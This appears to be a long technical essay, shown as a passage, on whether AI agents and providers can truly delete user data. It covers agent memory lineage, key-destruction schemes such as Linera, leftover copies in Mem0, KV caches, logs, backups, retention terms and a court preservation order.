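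One method reduced the Qwen3-8B model's score on the forgotten authors from 43.6% to 16.8%. With the memory store attached, the score rose to 30.1%, and with both memory and search it reached 36.9%. Adding memory raised the score for five of the six combinations of model and method. A company could therefore remove information from a model's weights and still sell an agent that reveals it, if the memory store has another copy.

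This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The paper's description of its data suggests that the memory store contained the forgotten authors, but a diagram caption states that it had no record of them. If the caption is right, the higher scores must have another explanation. The score also rewards words shared with the correct answer, not just correct facts. In one example, an answer that invented an author's upbringing and left out the parents' professions still scored 22.5%. The answer with memory correctly called the mother a zoologist, which suggests that some relevant information was available, but one example isn't enough to establish what the store contained.

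The search tool produced another false appearance of forgetting. After a different unlearning method, Qwen3-8B scored only 4.1% on the authors it was supposed to forget when it could search. But the agent had mostly stopped working, as 58% of its replies were empty and it scored just 5.3% on authors it was supposed to remember.

### What questioning cannot reach

An agent can answer only from what its software puts into its context. If its search misses a relevant record, the agent may appear to have forgotten it. *MemCut* deleted the messages that stated certain secrets and then questioned the agents. Agents that retrieved individual messages still worked out 57–60% of the secrets, compared with 96–99% when the models received the surviving evidence directly. Agents that retrieved whole sessions answered only 17–29% of the questions, although the surviving evidence was almost as revealing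 as before.

A poor search engine can make deletion look more successful than it was. Agents most often missed secrets that depended on connecting records about different people or companies. For example, a contract might name a firm, an official filing might name the firm's owner, and a dinner booking might name the owner's spouse. A question about the contract might not retrieve the dinner booking, but a better search engine could later find all three records. An agent that passed an audit could therefore start revealing the secret after a search upgrade, without receiving any new information.

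It can be hard to predict which question will reveal a piece of information, even when the information is easy to find. Before deletion, Copilot did not give a user's age in response to direct questions, sentence completion or urgent scenarios, but it disclosed the age while carrying out a related task. An auditor can ask only a finite number of questions, and a user could later ask one the auditor did not try.

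Soft-deleted embeddings never appear in an answer, but according to *Beyond Private Training* (2026), searches may still read them on nearly every query. An auditor would have to examine the search process to detect these reads.

Questioning an agent cannot uncover data in files it never reads. No question to Alice's assistant can reveal a door code left in a server log, a free database page or last night's backup. The assistant could fail to produce the code in every test. If the operator then restores the backup after a fault, the assistant could give the code to the next person who asks.

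## Tracing what was derived from a secret and destroying its keys

To delete the notes an agent wrote from Alice's message, an operator first has to identify them. Searching the memory store for 74200 finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. A more reliable method is to record each memory's lineage, meaning which other memories the agent wrote it from, and follow that record from the deleted message. This worked in the matched-agent tests, where the benchmark kept a complete record.

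Research on secure deletion traditionally dealt with data that an owner could identify, such as a file or a database row. *SoK*, a 2013 survey of the field by Reardon, Basin and Capkun, explicitly excluded "finding and deleting all derivative works of data". An agent's memory contains many such derivative works. In one experiment by Ameur and colleagues, a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 conversation turns.

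Some developers are trying to add lineage to existing agents. A planned command for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, would purge every memory derived from a given session, person or source, such as Gmail. The software has the session's identifier whenever it writes a memory, but stores it only in file paths and headings, which are hard to query. A later step also merges entries from different sessions. *Always-On Agents* points out that condensing memories this way destroys the lineage needed for deletion.

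### What counts as a parent

Ameur and colleagues compare two rules for recording lineage. Under the sound rule, a new memory's parents are everything in the model's context when it wrote the memory: the new messages, any earlier messages the software included, and every memory a search returned. Under the attributed rule, the parents are only the items that seem to have contributed. In their experiments, these were the three items whose embeddings were closest to the new memory's.

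Suppose the agent reads all of Monday's messages and writes a note about the dog's vet appointment. Under the sound rule, the door-code message is a parent of this note, even though the note doesn't mention the code. The attributed rule would probably not count that message as a parent.

The sound rule is wasteful, but it has a mathematical guarantee. Ameur and colleagues treat the model's output as a function of its context, its weights and chance. If the context contains neither Alice's message nor anything derived from it, the message cannot have affected what the model wrote. Applying this argument to each memory in the order of creation shows that nothing outside the message's lineage depends on the message's content. The software only has to record what went into the prompt, so nobody has to understand how the model works.

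The guarantee does not cover information that the weights already contain, that another message repeats, or that someone copied out of the system before the request. It also assumes that the source messages are independent, but messages in a conversation rarely are. The user in Ohrimenko's Paris example might also mention running next to the Seine, and no lineage record would connect the two messages because the user wrote both.

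The argument also has a smaller gap. It takes each memory's parents as given, but a search chooses some of them by ranking embeddings. If a note about the vet ranked third, nothing derived from Alice's message was a closer match. That reveals something about her message, though probably very little. A more practical danger is a tool that reads the memory store without going through the software that records lineage, because its output would have no recorded parents.

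### Keys that follow the lineage

If each message has its own encryption key, destroying that key leaves the agent's notes on the message readable, because the notes have separate keys. Linera, a scheme by Ameur and colleagues, computes each note's key from the keys of the messages and notes it was derived from, so destroying the message's key also makes the notes unreadable.

The keys for source messages come from a puncturable pseudorandom function, which generates billions of keys from one secret and lets the owner give up the ability to generate a particular key. Linera arranges the keys as the leaves of a binary tree whose root is a random 256-bit secret. Applying the hash function SHA-256 to the root with a 0 in front gives its left child, and with a 1 in front gives its right child. Each further level is produced the same way. Each memory has a random 32-bit tag, whose bits give the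 route from the root to a leaf. Nobody can feasibly run the hash function backwards, so a child does not reveal its parent.

*HOLEPUNCH* (Ratliff, Goh and colleagues, 2024), a file-deletion system that Linera draws on, illustrates puncturing with a tree of four leaves, $k_{00}$, $k_{01}$, $k_{10}$ and $k_{11}$. To delete $k_{10}$, the system discards the root and keeps two nodes, $k_0$ and $k_{11}$. It can still compute $k_{00}$ and $k_{01}$ from $k_0$, and it already has $k_{11}$. Computing $k_{10}$ would require $k_1$ or the root, and both are gone.

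With 32-bit tags, each puncture adds at most 32 nodes of 40 bytes each. After 100 requests to forget, the stored nodes, which Ameur and colleagues call the secret state, took up about 95 kilobytes. The operator can shrink the secret state by re-encrypting all surviving memories under a new root.

The key of a derived memory $o$ is

$$k_o = \mathrm{HKDF}\big(k_{p_1} \,\|\, \cdots \,\|\, k_{p_m} \,\|\, F(S,t_o);\ I_o\big)$$

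HKDF is a standard function for deriving keys, and $\|$ means joining strings end to end. Each $k_p$ is a parent's key, $F(S,t_o)$ is the leaf that the secret state $S$ gives for the memory's own tag $t_o$, and $I_o$ is a public label. The key of Alice's evening summary therefore depends on the keys of all the messages the model read that day, and the key of her profile entry depends on the key of the summary. When the operator punctures the tree at the tag of the door-code message, the system can no longer compute that message's key, so it cannot compute the keys of the summary and the profile entry either.

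The operator doesn't have to find the summary or the profile entry, because any copies left in last night's backup or in the spare memory of a flash drive are encrypted with keys that the system can no longer compute. Each derived memory also has its own leaf, so Alice can have the agent forget an incorrect fact without losing the messages it came from.

Linera stores embeddings in groups (of up to 64 in these experiments) and encrypts each group with a key that depends on the keys of all its members. When a user asks the agent to forget one embedding, the system decrypts the group in working memory, punctures the tree, and saves the remaining embeddings under a new key. Any old copy of the group becomes unreadable.

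Ameur and colleagues prove that, unless the underlying cryptography is broken, this protects the content of forgotten memories from an attacker who watches the encrypted storage from the beginning and later steals the current secret state. The lineage is not secret, because the system has to read it before it can compute any keys. The attacker could therefore see when Alice sent the message, how long it was and how many notes the agent wrote from it.

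### What the attacker recovered

The largest test used Qwen2.5-7B to write memories from ten long conversations with 5,953 turns and 71 planted secrets. The researchers asked the system to forget the secrets, then tried to recover them using every file and all the current keys. They searched for the exact secrets in readable records and in raw bytes, tried to identify them from embeddings, and looked for readable notes that still mentioned the topic of a forgotten message.

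The researchers tested two ways of writing notes. In one, the model summarized a whole session at a time and also read three earlier notes. In the other, it read only four turns at a time and no earlier notes.

| Method of deletion | Secrets leaked, session summaries | Secrets leaked, four-turn windows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Separate keys for each record, or a new key for each period | 67 of 71 | 69 of 71 |
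| Linera with the attributed rule | 13 of 71 | 0 of 71 |
| Linera with the sound rule | 0 of 71 | 0 of 71 |

The 67 leaks are strong evidence against relying on separate keys. They all came from the model's own notes, which contained the exact secret in 60 cases. Under the attributed rule, the attack never found an exact secret, but 13 topics leaked. In a smaller run, the researchers traced such leaks to summaries that included the planted message but were not close enough to it for the rule to count the message as a parent.

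The zeros for the sound rule are less informative because they follow almost directly from the scheme's design. The attack looked for readable descendants, and the sound rule leaves none, so the test mainly confirms that the software recorded the lineage and destroyed the keys as intended. Alone, zero out of 71 is consistent with a true leak rate of up to 4.1%, so the proof is a better reason to expect no leaks. No such proof supports the attributed rule's zero with four-turn windows.

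### Deleted text in a history file

Ameur and colleagues also tried deleting secrets from Mem0, an open-source memory layer that developers add to their own agents. They sent it six messages, two of which contained three secrets in total, including a door code. Mem0 wrote 11 memories. They then searched for the topics they wanted forgotten and called Mem0's delete function on every match, which removed three memories. None of the remaining memories mentioned a secret.

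All three secrets were still on disk. Mem0 keeps a history of each memory in an SQLite file, and its delete function writes the old text into that file. The embedding database had also kept the secrets. In a longer run with 60 messages and a larger model, the researchers deleted 20 memories and then found six secrets in the history file.

According to Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely*, deleting memories satisfies users' requests for erasure under European and Californian privacy law. That claim is hard to reconcile with a delete function that saves another copy of the text. The experiment used version 2.2.1 with its default local storage, so it doesn't show what Mem0's hosted service keeps.

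With Linera added to Mem0, the attack found none of the secrets, but the agent lost nearly everything else. Only one of the 11 memories survived the short run, and three of 130 survived the long one. Mem0 shows its model the last ten messages whenever it writes a memory, so under the sound rule one forgotten message counts as a parent of many unrelated notes.

### How much else the agent forgets

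Suppose the agent wrote a memory from $f$ source turns, counting those behind any earlier notes it read, and users later ask it to forget a random share $p$ of all turns. Each source turn survives with probability $1-p$. Under the sound rule, the memory survives only if all its sources do, which has a probability of about

$$(1-p)^f$$

With four-turn windows, $f$ averaged 3.8. The formula predicts that forgetting 1% of turns will erase 3.7% of the agent's derived memories, and Ameur and colleagues measured 3.8%. With session summaries, $f$ averaged 181.5 because each summary drew on earlier ones, which drew on still earlier ones. Forgetting 1% of turns erased 73.0% of the memories in that case.

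Putting 181.5 into the formula gives a loss of 84%, which is clearly too high. The average hides a wide spread, since memories from the first few sessions have few sources while later ones can have hundreds. If half the memories had three sources and half had 360, the average would still be 181.5. But 97% of the first half would survive, compared with 3% of the second, so the agent would lose only 50% of its memories. The correct method is to apply the formula to each of the $N$ memories separately and then take the average:

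$$\text{share lost} = 1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p)^{f_i}$$

This predicts a loss of 77.2% for the session summaries. The remaining difference from 73.0% may be chance, because the researchers averaged only three random selections of turns, and selecting one early turn can remove many later memories. In the selection they used to test the agent's answers, the loss was 63%.

In a smaller run with session summaries, forgetting one turn erased 58 derived memories on average and as many as 234. A user like Alice who asked the agent to forget one message containing a door code would probably be surprised to lose dozens of notes about other subjects.

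The simplest remedy is to have the model read less text each time it writes a note. Ameur and colleagues tested several window sizes with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on two conversations containing 11 planted secrets. They scored the agent's answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct ones.

| Text the model read for each note | Average source turns | Memories lost when users forget 1% of turns | Answer score before forgetting | Secrets leaked with separate keys |
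|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 turns | 2.0 | 2.0% | 23.5 | 11 of 11 |
| 4 turns | 3.8 | 3.9% | 24.1 | 10 of 11 |
| 8 turns | 7.0 | 7.0% | 20.7 | 8 of 11 |
| 16 turns | 11.7 | 12.0% | 18.2 | 6 of 11 |
| A whole session and three earlier notes | 126.2 | 64.4% | 12.9 | 7 of 11 |

Linera with the sound rule leaked none of the secrets at any window size. Short windows also produced better answers, although the scores come from only 60 questions. But the model copied more secrets word for word when it read less text, so short windows are riskier for an operator who doesn't track lineage.

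### Rewriting what was lost

An operator can also rewrite the lost notes. After each deletion request, the model rereads the surviving messages from every affected session and summarizes them again. The new notes are derived only from surviving messages, so the guarantee still holds.

In the test with the 7B model, the researchers scored only questions whose evidence had survived, so that any drop would reflect the loss of information nobody had asked the agent to forget. With session summaries, forgetting 1% of turns lowered the answer score from 27.8 to 13.8. Rewriting 169 of the 272 sessions brought the score back to 27.9 and took 19 minutes on one GPU. Forgetting 10% left no derived memory and lowered the score to 2.0, but rewriting all the sessions restored it to 27.3. With four-turn windows, forgetting 1% lowered the score only from 31.8 to 30.7, and rewriting 57 windows restored it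 fully.

This requires the operator to keep the original messages, because a service that extracts facts and then discards the conversation would have nothing to rewrite the facts from.

In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) could restore far less. Their method withdraws every descendant of a deleted item, tries to rebuild each one from what remains, and puts a replacement into use only after it passes a check. They tested it on records of agents using tools and carrying out long tasks. After a source was deleted, corrected or became outdated, six existing memory systems left 69.8–94.3% of the affected memories available. The new method left none, which follows from its design because the researchers gave it a complete record of what was derived from what.

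After deletions, however, the method rebuilt only 22.4% of the memories it considered repairable on one benchmark and 5.1% on the other. Attempting every possible repair would have raised these figures only to 24.6% and 5.5%. Many of the memories, such as a final answer calculated from a deleted record, couldn't be rebuilt without the deleted item. A summary of 30 messages is easier to rewrite after one is deleted, because the other 29 remain. Ameur and colleagues also point out that withdrawing a memory from use doesn't protect it from someone who later steals the storage.

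### Tracking which messages influenced a reply

Ohrimenko's system, DeLLM, applies the same strict rule to chat messages. For each reply, it records which messages were in the model's context. When the user deletes a message, DeLLM uses this record to remove every reply that depended on it, directly or indirectly.

An ordinary chatbot normally includes the previous exchange in the context of the next reply, so each reply depends on everything before it. Deleting one message this way would therefore remove the rest of the conversation. DeLLM instead searches all past messages and gives the model at most five that are similar to the new question, whether or not they are recent.

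Ohrimenko tested this with invented people who shared ten facts about themselves and then asked the system to remove one. An agent with ordinary memory still answered 96% or 98.5% of questions about the removed facts correctly, depending on the model. DeLLM answered 2.5% correctly, close to the 1–1.7% the models got by guessing with no memory. It still answered every question about the remaining facts correctly.

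For 20 of these people, Ohrimenko compared DeLLM with a system that deletes every message similar to the one the user wants removed. With a strict definition of similarity, that system missed replies that referred to the fact indirectly. To match DeLLM's deletion rate, it had to delete so many messages that its accuracy on the other facts fell from 100% to 25.8%.

The small context reduces accuracy. On long conversations between people, DeLLM answered 79% of questions correctly with one model and 69% with another, compared with 84% and 76% when the models could read the whole conversation. The deletion tests also specified exactly which message to remove, whereas a real user might write "forget where I live". Ohrimenko suggests showing the user all the messages the system would delete and asking for confirmation.

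Even a successful deletion may leave every word on disk, because DeLLM only has to keep the messages out of the model's context.

### Replaying a session without the secret

To clean a session that is still running, Yao and colleagues restart it from a checkpoint before the secret arrived and replay the rest without it. If a session has $T$ steps and the secret arrives at step $\tau$, exact forgetting can require

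$$T-\tau+1$$

new steps. In a session of 100 steps, a code that arrives at step 90 costs 11 steps to forget, while one that arrives at step 5 costs 96. Yao and colleagues prove that no exact method can always do better, because every saved state from step $\tau$ onwards may contain traces of the secret. Each clean state has to come from the one before it.

Cutting only the secret out of the KV cache, the model's stored calculations, can leave traces of it in later entries, because the model calculated those entries while it could read the secret. In three sets of tests, the agent still leaked the secret in 13%, 63% and 93% of episodes after this shortcut. The shortcut also disrupted the agent's actions more than doing nothing. Removing everything derived from the secret stopped the leaks but left the agent without summaries and plans it would have made anyway.

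Replay leaked nothing and reproduced the behaviour of an agent that had never seen the secret. When the two agents used the same source of randomness, their outputs were identical in all 450 comparisons. In another test, the agent had to choose between two similar companies after the user had withdrawn an objection to one of them. An agent that had never heard the objection avoided that company 32% of the time. After the researchers deleted the objection from the memory store, the agent still avoided the company every time. After replay, it did so 32% of the time.

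Replay processed an average of 133 tokens (pieces of text), compared with 1,235 for a complete restart. Most of this saving came from reusing the clean beginning of the session. Ordinary caching can do that too, and it reduces the number to 202. The rest of the saving depended on knowing which later steps were unrelated to the secret. The researchers knew this because they had scripted the sessions, but a real operator would find it hard to tell.

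The guarantee also requires everything that reaches the agent after the secret to be the same as if the secret had never arrived. That is plausible when the agent works alone with tools whose results the operator can reproduce, but much less so in a conversation. For example, Alice would never have written "Send that to the dog walker" without first giving the agent the code. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that replay does not cover human messages that would have been different and cannot reverse an email the agent has already sent.

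Replay cleans the running session but can leave old data in storage. Linera makes stored data unreadable but does not cover what was in working memory when the user asked the agent to forget.

### Can an operator show that the key is gone?

Ameur and colleagues write that, after a request, the operator "can show that no key exists, anywhere" for the forgotten message or its descendants. They consider this stronger than a deletion receipt, which is the operator's signed statement that it carried out the deletion. But their proof assumes that the attacker never obtained the secret state from before the request, so it cannot establish that nobody has a copy.

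Suppose the operator backs up both the encrypted memories and the secret state on Sunday, and on Monday Alice asks the agent to forget her code. The operator punctures the current state, but Sunday's copy of the state can still generate the key to her message. Anyone who has both backups can decrypt the message, the summary and the profile entry, along with everything else Alice has the agent forget after Sunday, even years later.

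Such a copy could survive by accident. Linera saves its new state in a temporary file, then renames it to replace the old one. This prevents a crash from leaving a half-written state, but it does not overwrite the old data, which a flash drive may keep in its spare memory. Ameur and colleagues intend the computer's key store to encrypt the state file, and they suggest using a hardware security module or a TPM, a chip that protects small secrets. Encryption protects a leftover copy only if that hardware can no longer decrypt it.

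Ratliff and colleagues assume that disks and flash drives never really erase anything, so they encrypt the tree of keys under a master key that the TPM stores while the computer is off. Each deletion replaces the master key, which makes older versions of the tree unreadable unless someone has the previous master key. *Lethe* (Chou, Conrad-Shah and colleagues, 2023) similarly reduces secure deletion on any storage medium to erasing one key from a small, securely erasable store.

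An operator who uses such a design has to prove that it destroyed every copy of one small secret, instead of proving that it cleaned every database, index and backup. Special hardware can make its claim more credible, but a 32-byte key is very easy to copy. Reardon and colleagues credit Boneh and Lipton with the first scheme for deleting data by destroying keys. Boneh and Lipton designed it for backup tapes and proposed writing each new master key on paper or a floppy disk and physically destroying the old one. Someone who watched the paper burn still could not know whether anyone had photographed it.

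Modern chips have the same weakness. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020) examines restricting payments by deleting a signing key, and objects that deletion inside a trusted module "requires complete trust in the correct implementation" of its software. The operator also has a good reason to keep a spare copy of the key, because users lose all their stored memories if the only chip that holds it fails. The operator would have to update or destroy every spare whenever a user asks the agent to forget something.

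An auditor who receives the current secret state can check that it no longer generates the key to Alice's message. This check takes far less work than searching every backup for the code, but it can't show whether copies of the state from before her request still exist.

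## Caches, logs, backups and court-ordered retention

Encryption keys tied to lineage protect what an agent writes to its memory store. But each time Alice's assistant answers her, the service also copies her words into caches and logs, and later into backups. Most of these copies expire on a schedule the provider sets, whatever happens to the memory store.

### What a key-value cache contains

For each token, or piece of text, that a language model reads, every layer of the model calculates lists of numbers called a key and a value. To write the next token, the model calculates another list, the query, and compares it with all the earlier keys. The comparison decides how much weight each earlier value gets. If $q$ is the query, $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and value of token $i$, and $d$ is the length of a key, the standard calculation is

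$$\sum_i w_i v_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_j e^{q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the system can save them in the KV cache. They take much more space than the text. If a model has 30 layers and each layer stores 1,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token takes 60 kilobytes and a 1,024-token prompt takes about 61 megabytes.

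OpenAI points out that its cache stores these numbers, not the tokens themselves. This is limited protection, because the numbers depend on the text. Someone who had the cache and the model's weights could run the same prompt with each of the 100,000 possible door codes and see which one gave matching numbers. Outsiders don't have the weights of OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI encrypts cache entries that it moves to storage.

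### How long cache entries last

Providers often keep the cache after the model has answered, because an agent's next prompt usually begins with the same instructions and conversation. If the beginning is identical, the system can reuse the saved numbers.

Suppose the agent deletes Alice's code from its memory. Its next prompt can match the old cache entry only up to the point where the text changed. But the old entry remains until it expires, and OpenAI gives developers no way to clear it manually.

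When OpenAI introduced prompt caching, it said that it always removed entries within an hour of their last use. The maximum is now 24 hours, and OpenAI may move entries to storage on the machines that run the model. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, says entries move to storage when memory is full. For newer models, developers can choose a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes or 12 hours, but OpenAI may keep entries longer.

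Google has made a similar change. Its *Vertex AI and zero data retention* described a cache that existed only in memory, while the more recent *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* describes a second cache in durable storage, which is on by default for supported models. Anthropic's cache entries last five minutes by default, or an hour if the developer pays more, according to its *Prompt caching*. The company keeps them in memory and promises to delete them promptly when they expire.

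Moving data from memory to storage makes deletion harder to verify. Ordinary memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but old pages on a flash drive can remain readable to anyone who still has the encryption key.

These terms apply to developers who build their own assistants on the companies' models. A developer can partly test them, because OpenAI and Anthropic report how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. The developer could resend Alice's old prompt a day later and check whether the number is zero.

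With OpenAI, neither result would be conclusive. Each entry is stored on a particular machine, so a request that reaches a different machine finds nothing even if the entry still exists. OpenAI may also charge the lower price for cached tokens without having reused any stored numbers. The test itself can change the cache, because finding an entry can extend its life and failing to find one normally adds a new copy of Alice's prompt.

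Another user might exploit the same information. OpenAI and Anthropic do not share caches between organizations, and since February 2026 Anthropic has also kept separate caches for each workspace within an organization on its own service. But one developer's organization may serve thousands of users. OpenAI warns that someone could submit guesses and watch for cache hits, and suggests giving each user a separate cache key to prevent this. The attacker would have to reproduce the entire saved part of the prompt, so guessing the five digits would rarely be enough.

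### Memory that is free but not empty

When a cache entry expires, the software can release its memory without erasing it. As with a deleted file, the old numbers then stay until another program writes over them. To remove them immediately, the operator has to overwrite the memory before releasing it. A promise to "delete" an entry could mean either procedure.

In 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw in some graphics processors from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. It let one program read data that another had left in the processor's local memory, a small, fast work area. The researchers used it to reconstruct a language model's answers, but the attacker had to be able to run a program on the same processor. The finding shows that hardware makers had not always cleared memory between programs, but not that cloud providers' caches leak, because a large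 KV cache would normally be in the processor's main memory.

### Logs and backups

By default, OpenAI keeps logs of developers' use of its models for up to 30 days to detect abuse. The logs can contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, such as automatic classifiers' scores. Anthropic deletes developers' inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, except where it has a legal duty to keep them or its rules have been violated.

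Some derived records last longer than the text they describe. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for up to two years and their classifier scores for up to seven. A score could show that someone once had a conversation about weapons or self-harm, though it wouldn't reveal details such as a door code.

Whether other copies exist depends on how the developer built the assistant. OpenAI stores a developer's search indexes until the developer deletes them, and then for another 30 days. Developers also collect traces, which record each step an agent takes, including its prompts and tool use. Anthropic's *API and data retention* explains that developers can send traces from Anthropic's software to a monitoring company, which keeps them under its own rules. Anthropic also stores transcripts of some sessions that employees run on their own computers. Employers can retrieve these transcripts, which are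 kept for six years by default.

Backups add a further delay. Companies can use an OpenAI tool to look up files that employees saved in ChatGPT. After someone deletes a file, the tool may return "File not found in workspace", but OpenAI may keep the file in backups for up to 30 more days. That message is accurate for the live system, but an auditor who relied on it could wrongly conclude that no copies remained.

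An operator that restores a backup has to repeat every deletion made since the backup, so it needs a list of what users deleted. The list can identify records by number and leave out their text.

### What the companies say about a deleted chat

This table gives the current terms for personal accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

| What happens to | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
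| The deleted chat | Leaves the account at once and OpenAI's systems within 30 days | Leaves the history at once and Anthropic's storage within 30 days | Complete deletion takes around two months |
| Memory made from it | A saved memory can remain | Entries remain until the user deletes them | Google tells users to delete the chat to stop Gemini from using it |
| Chats kept for safety or review | Longer if security or the law requires it | Up to two years if flagged | Up to three years if a person reviewed them |
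| Copies separated from the account | Exempt from the 30-day limit | Up to five years, if the user allowed training | Reviewed chats stay for up to three years |

Private modes leave copies too. OpenAI may keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, and Google keeps one for 72 hours, partly in case its systems fail.

Separating a chat from an account protects the user's identity but makes deletion harder. Google says it doesn't delete reviewed chats when users delete their activity because the chats are no longer connected to the account. If Alice's message named her building, the text could still be harmful, and she would have no obvious way to have it found and removed.

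Deleted memories can also return. OpenAI lets users delete everything in ChatGPT's memory summary and turn memory off, but this leaves their past chats in place. If Alice turns memory on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from those chats, including one of her door code.

People who use AI at work or university may not be able to delete their chats. Stony Brook University's *Understanding Gemini Chat Retention* tells staff and students that they cannot delete individual Gemini chats, which remain for 18 months.

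Alice can check only a small part of these terms. She can see that a chat has left her history, and OpenAI's *How to Delete and Archive Chats in ChatGPT* suggests requesting a data export to confirm which chats are still stored in the account. She can't expect the export to include a chat that OpenAI has separated from her account, or a copy in a backup. She also can't tell whether a chat left OpenAI's systems after 30 days or 300.

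### What "zero data retention" leaves out

Some business customers of Anthropic and OpenAI have zero data retention agreements. Under these agreements, Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after it returns an answer. OpenAI leaves customers' content out of its abuse logs and stops certain features from saving it. Neither company offers these agreements for personal accounts.

Despite the name, both arrangements let the company keep some data. OpenAI may keep encrypted cache entries for up to 24 hours. If its automatic scan finds possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for a person to review. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers.

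The agreements are particularly ill-suited to agents with long-term memory. OpenAI's agreement does not cover its services for storing conversations, files and search indexes, and Anthropic's does not cover the agents it hosts for developers. Anthropic's memory tool is covered only because the developer stores the memories, so Alice's code would be in the developer's database instead of Anthropic's.

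A customer can also lose this protection without noticing. If a customer with such an agreement uses a feature that stores data, Anthropic does not block the request, and the feature's ordinary retention period applies. An auditor therefore has to check both whether the customer has an agreement and which features the agent used.

In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for its most capable models, even for customers who had zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze of OpenAI, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. A provider that deletes each conversation immediately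 can't connect the two.

OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, runs automatic checks across related conversations and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the text. The customer either stores the text or holds the encryption keys while OpenAI stores it. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that Anthropic announced a similar system when it launched Claude Fable 5.1, after complaints from business customers. That headline overstates the change, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* shows that 30-day retention is still the default for these models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. Eligible customers can use some of them with zero retention, but only until the new system is ready.

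A customer who holds the only decryption key can destroy it without waiting for the provider. This makes deletion of the stored text easier to verify, but the provider's computers still have to process readable text, and the customer must trust the provider to keep no other copy. Anthropic keeps a log, which reviewers cannot change, of every time a reviewer opens a retained conversation. The log could help establish who read Alice's message, but not whether Anthropic later deleted it.

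### The order to keep deleted chats

In 2025, a US court required OpenAI to keep conversations that it had promised to delete. The New York Times and other plaintiffs suing the company had asked for the order in case the conversations contained evidence. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) describes what the order covered, but it is partly an argument against the order, which OpenAI was fighting.

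The order applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to developers without zero data retention. OpenAI had to keep their content indefinitely, including chats it would normally have removed within 30 days of a user deleting them. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu were exempt. The judge had confirmed at a hearing on 27 May that Enterprise was excluded. Customers using zero data retention were unaffected because OpenAI had never stored their content.

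OpenAI asked the magistrate judge to reconsider and appealed to the district judge. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, but in October it said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September 2025, which the Times was still demanding. It was no longer required to keep conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom. OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access the remaining data, and that it would not give it to the Times or the court "at this time".

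If Alice had deleted her chat in June 2025, it would have disappeared from her history immediately, just as it would have a year earlier. She could not have learned about the retained copy by questioning ChatGPT, because OpenAI kept it in a separate system for legal purposes only. She could have learned of the order from the news or OpenAI's announcement, but not by testing the product.

OpenAI's terms already allowed it to keep deleted chats when legally required, and Anthropic and Google make the same exception. Better deletion technology wouldn't prevent this. If OpenAI had planned to erase chats by destroying their encryption keys, an order to preserve the chats would presumably have covered the keys too. Data that a company never stores are safer, because an order to keep existing records doesn't apply to them.

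### Copies in other services

Agents often give information to other companies while working. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. OpenAI tells developers that anything an agent sends to another company's MCP server falls under that company's retention policy. Google says that it neither controls nor monitors the custom servers that users connect to Gemini.

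Alice may not know that her assistant has shared something. ChatGPT can use remembered details to write a web search, for example by adding a user's dietary preferences to a search for restaurants. Anthropic warns that when Claude fetches a web page, the website's owner may keep a record of the address requested. If Claude put a private detail in that address, the record would include it.

Copies also pass from other services into AI systems. If Alice connects her email to ChatGPT and then disconnects it, chats that used her emails remain until she deletes those chats. If she deletes an email from Gmail, Gemini may keep using what it learned from the email for several days.

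Even within one company, deletion may not cover everything the agent made. When Gemini carries out tasks, it can save files on a remote computer that Google provides, and these may contain sensitive information from connected apps. Deleting Gemini activity does not delete those files, so the user has to clear them through a separate setting. According to Google, deleting a shared chat does not delete its public link either.

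Other people may have copies that Google cannot reach. Gemini users can build and share small apps, and an app's creator can save whatever its users enter, including in storage outside Google.

To have all these copies removed, Alice would need to know where her assistant had sent the code. The agent's traces could show this, but they might also contain the code. If the operator deletes the traces first to honour her request, it may lose the best record of which other companies to contact.

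## Testing whether a trained model has lost what it learned

If a company has trained a model on Alice's chat, deleting every stored copy of her door code doesn't change the model. The company can't simply overwrite the code in the weights either, because it has no separate entry there.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked for facts inside language models by switching off neurons, the small units that carry out many of a model's calculations. They usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. The same neuron can also contribute to several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, one neuron helps produce the word "John" both when the question is who wrote a certain Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

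Anthropic has experimented with a method called GRAM, which keeps some knowledge in a known part of a model from the start. Developers add groups of extra neurons to the model, and training on text about a sensitive subject changes only that subject's group, which they can later remove. The results are preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied the method to its production models. GRAM also separates knowledge by category, and adding a separate group for each user's chats would be far less practical.

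### Exact, certified and heuristic unlearning

Let $A$ be the training procedure, $D$ the training data, $F$ the forget set (here, Alice's chat) and $U$ the unlearning method. Unlearning is exact if $U(A(D),F)$ has the same probability distribution as the retrained reference $A(D\setminus F)$, the model trained without the chat. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on the same data usually end with different weights.

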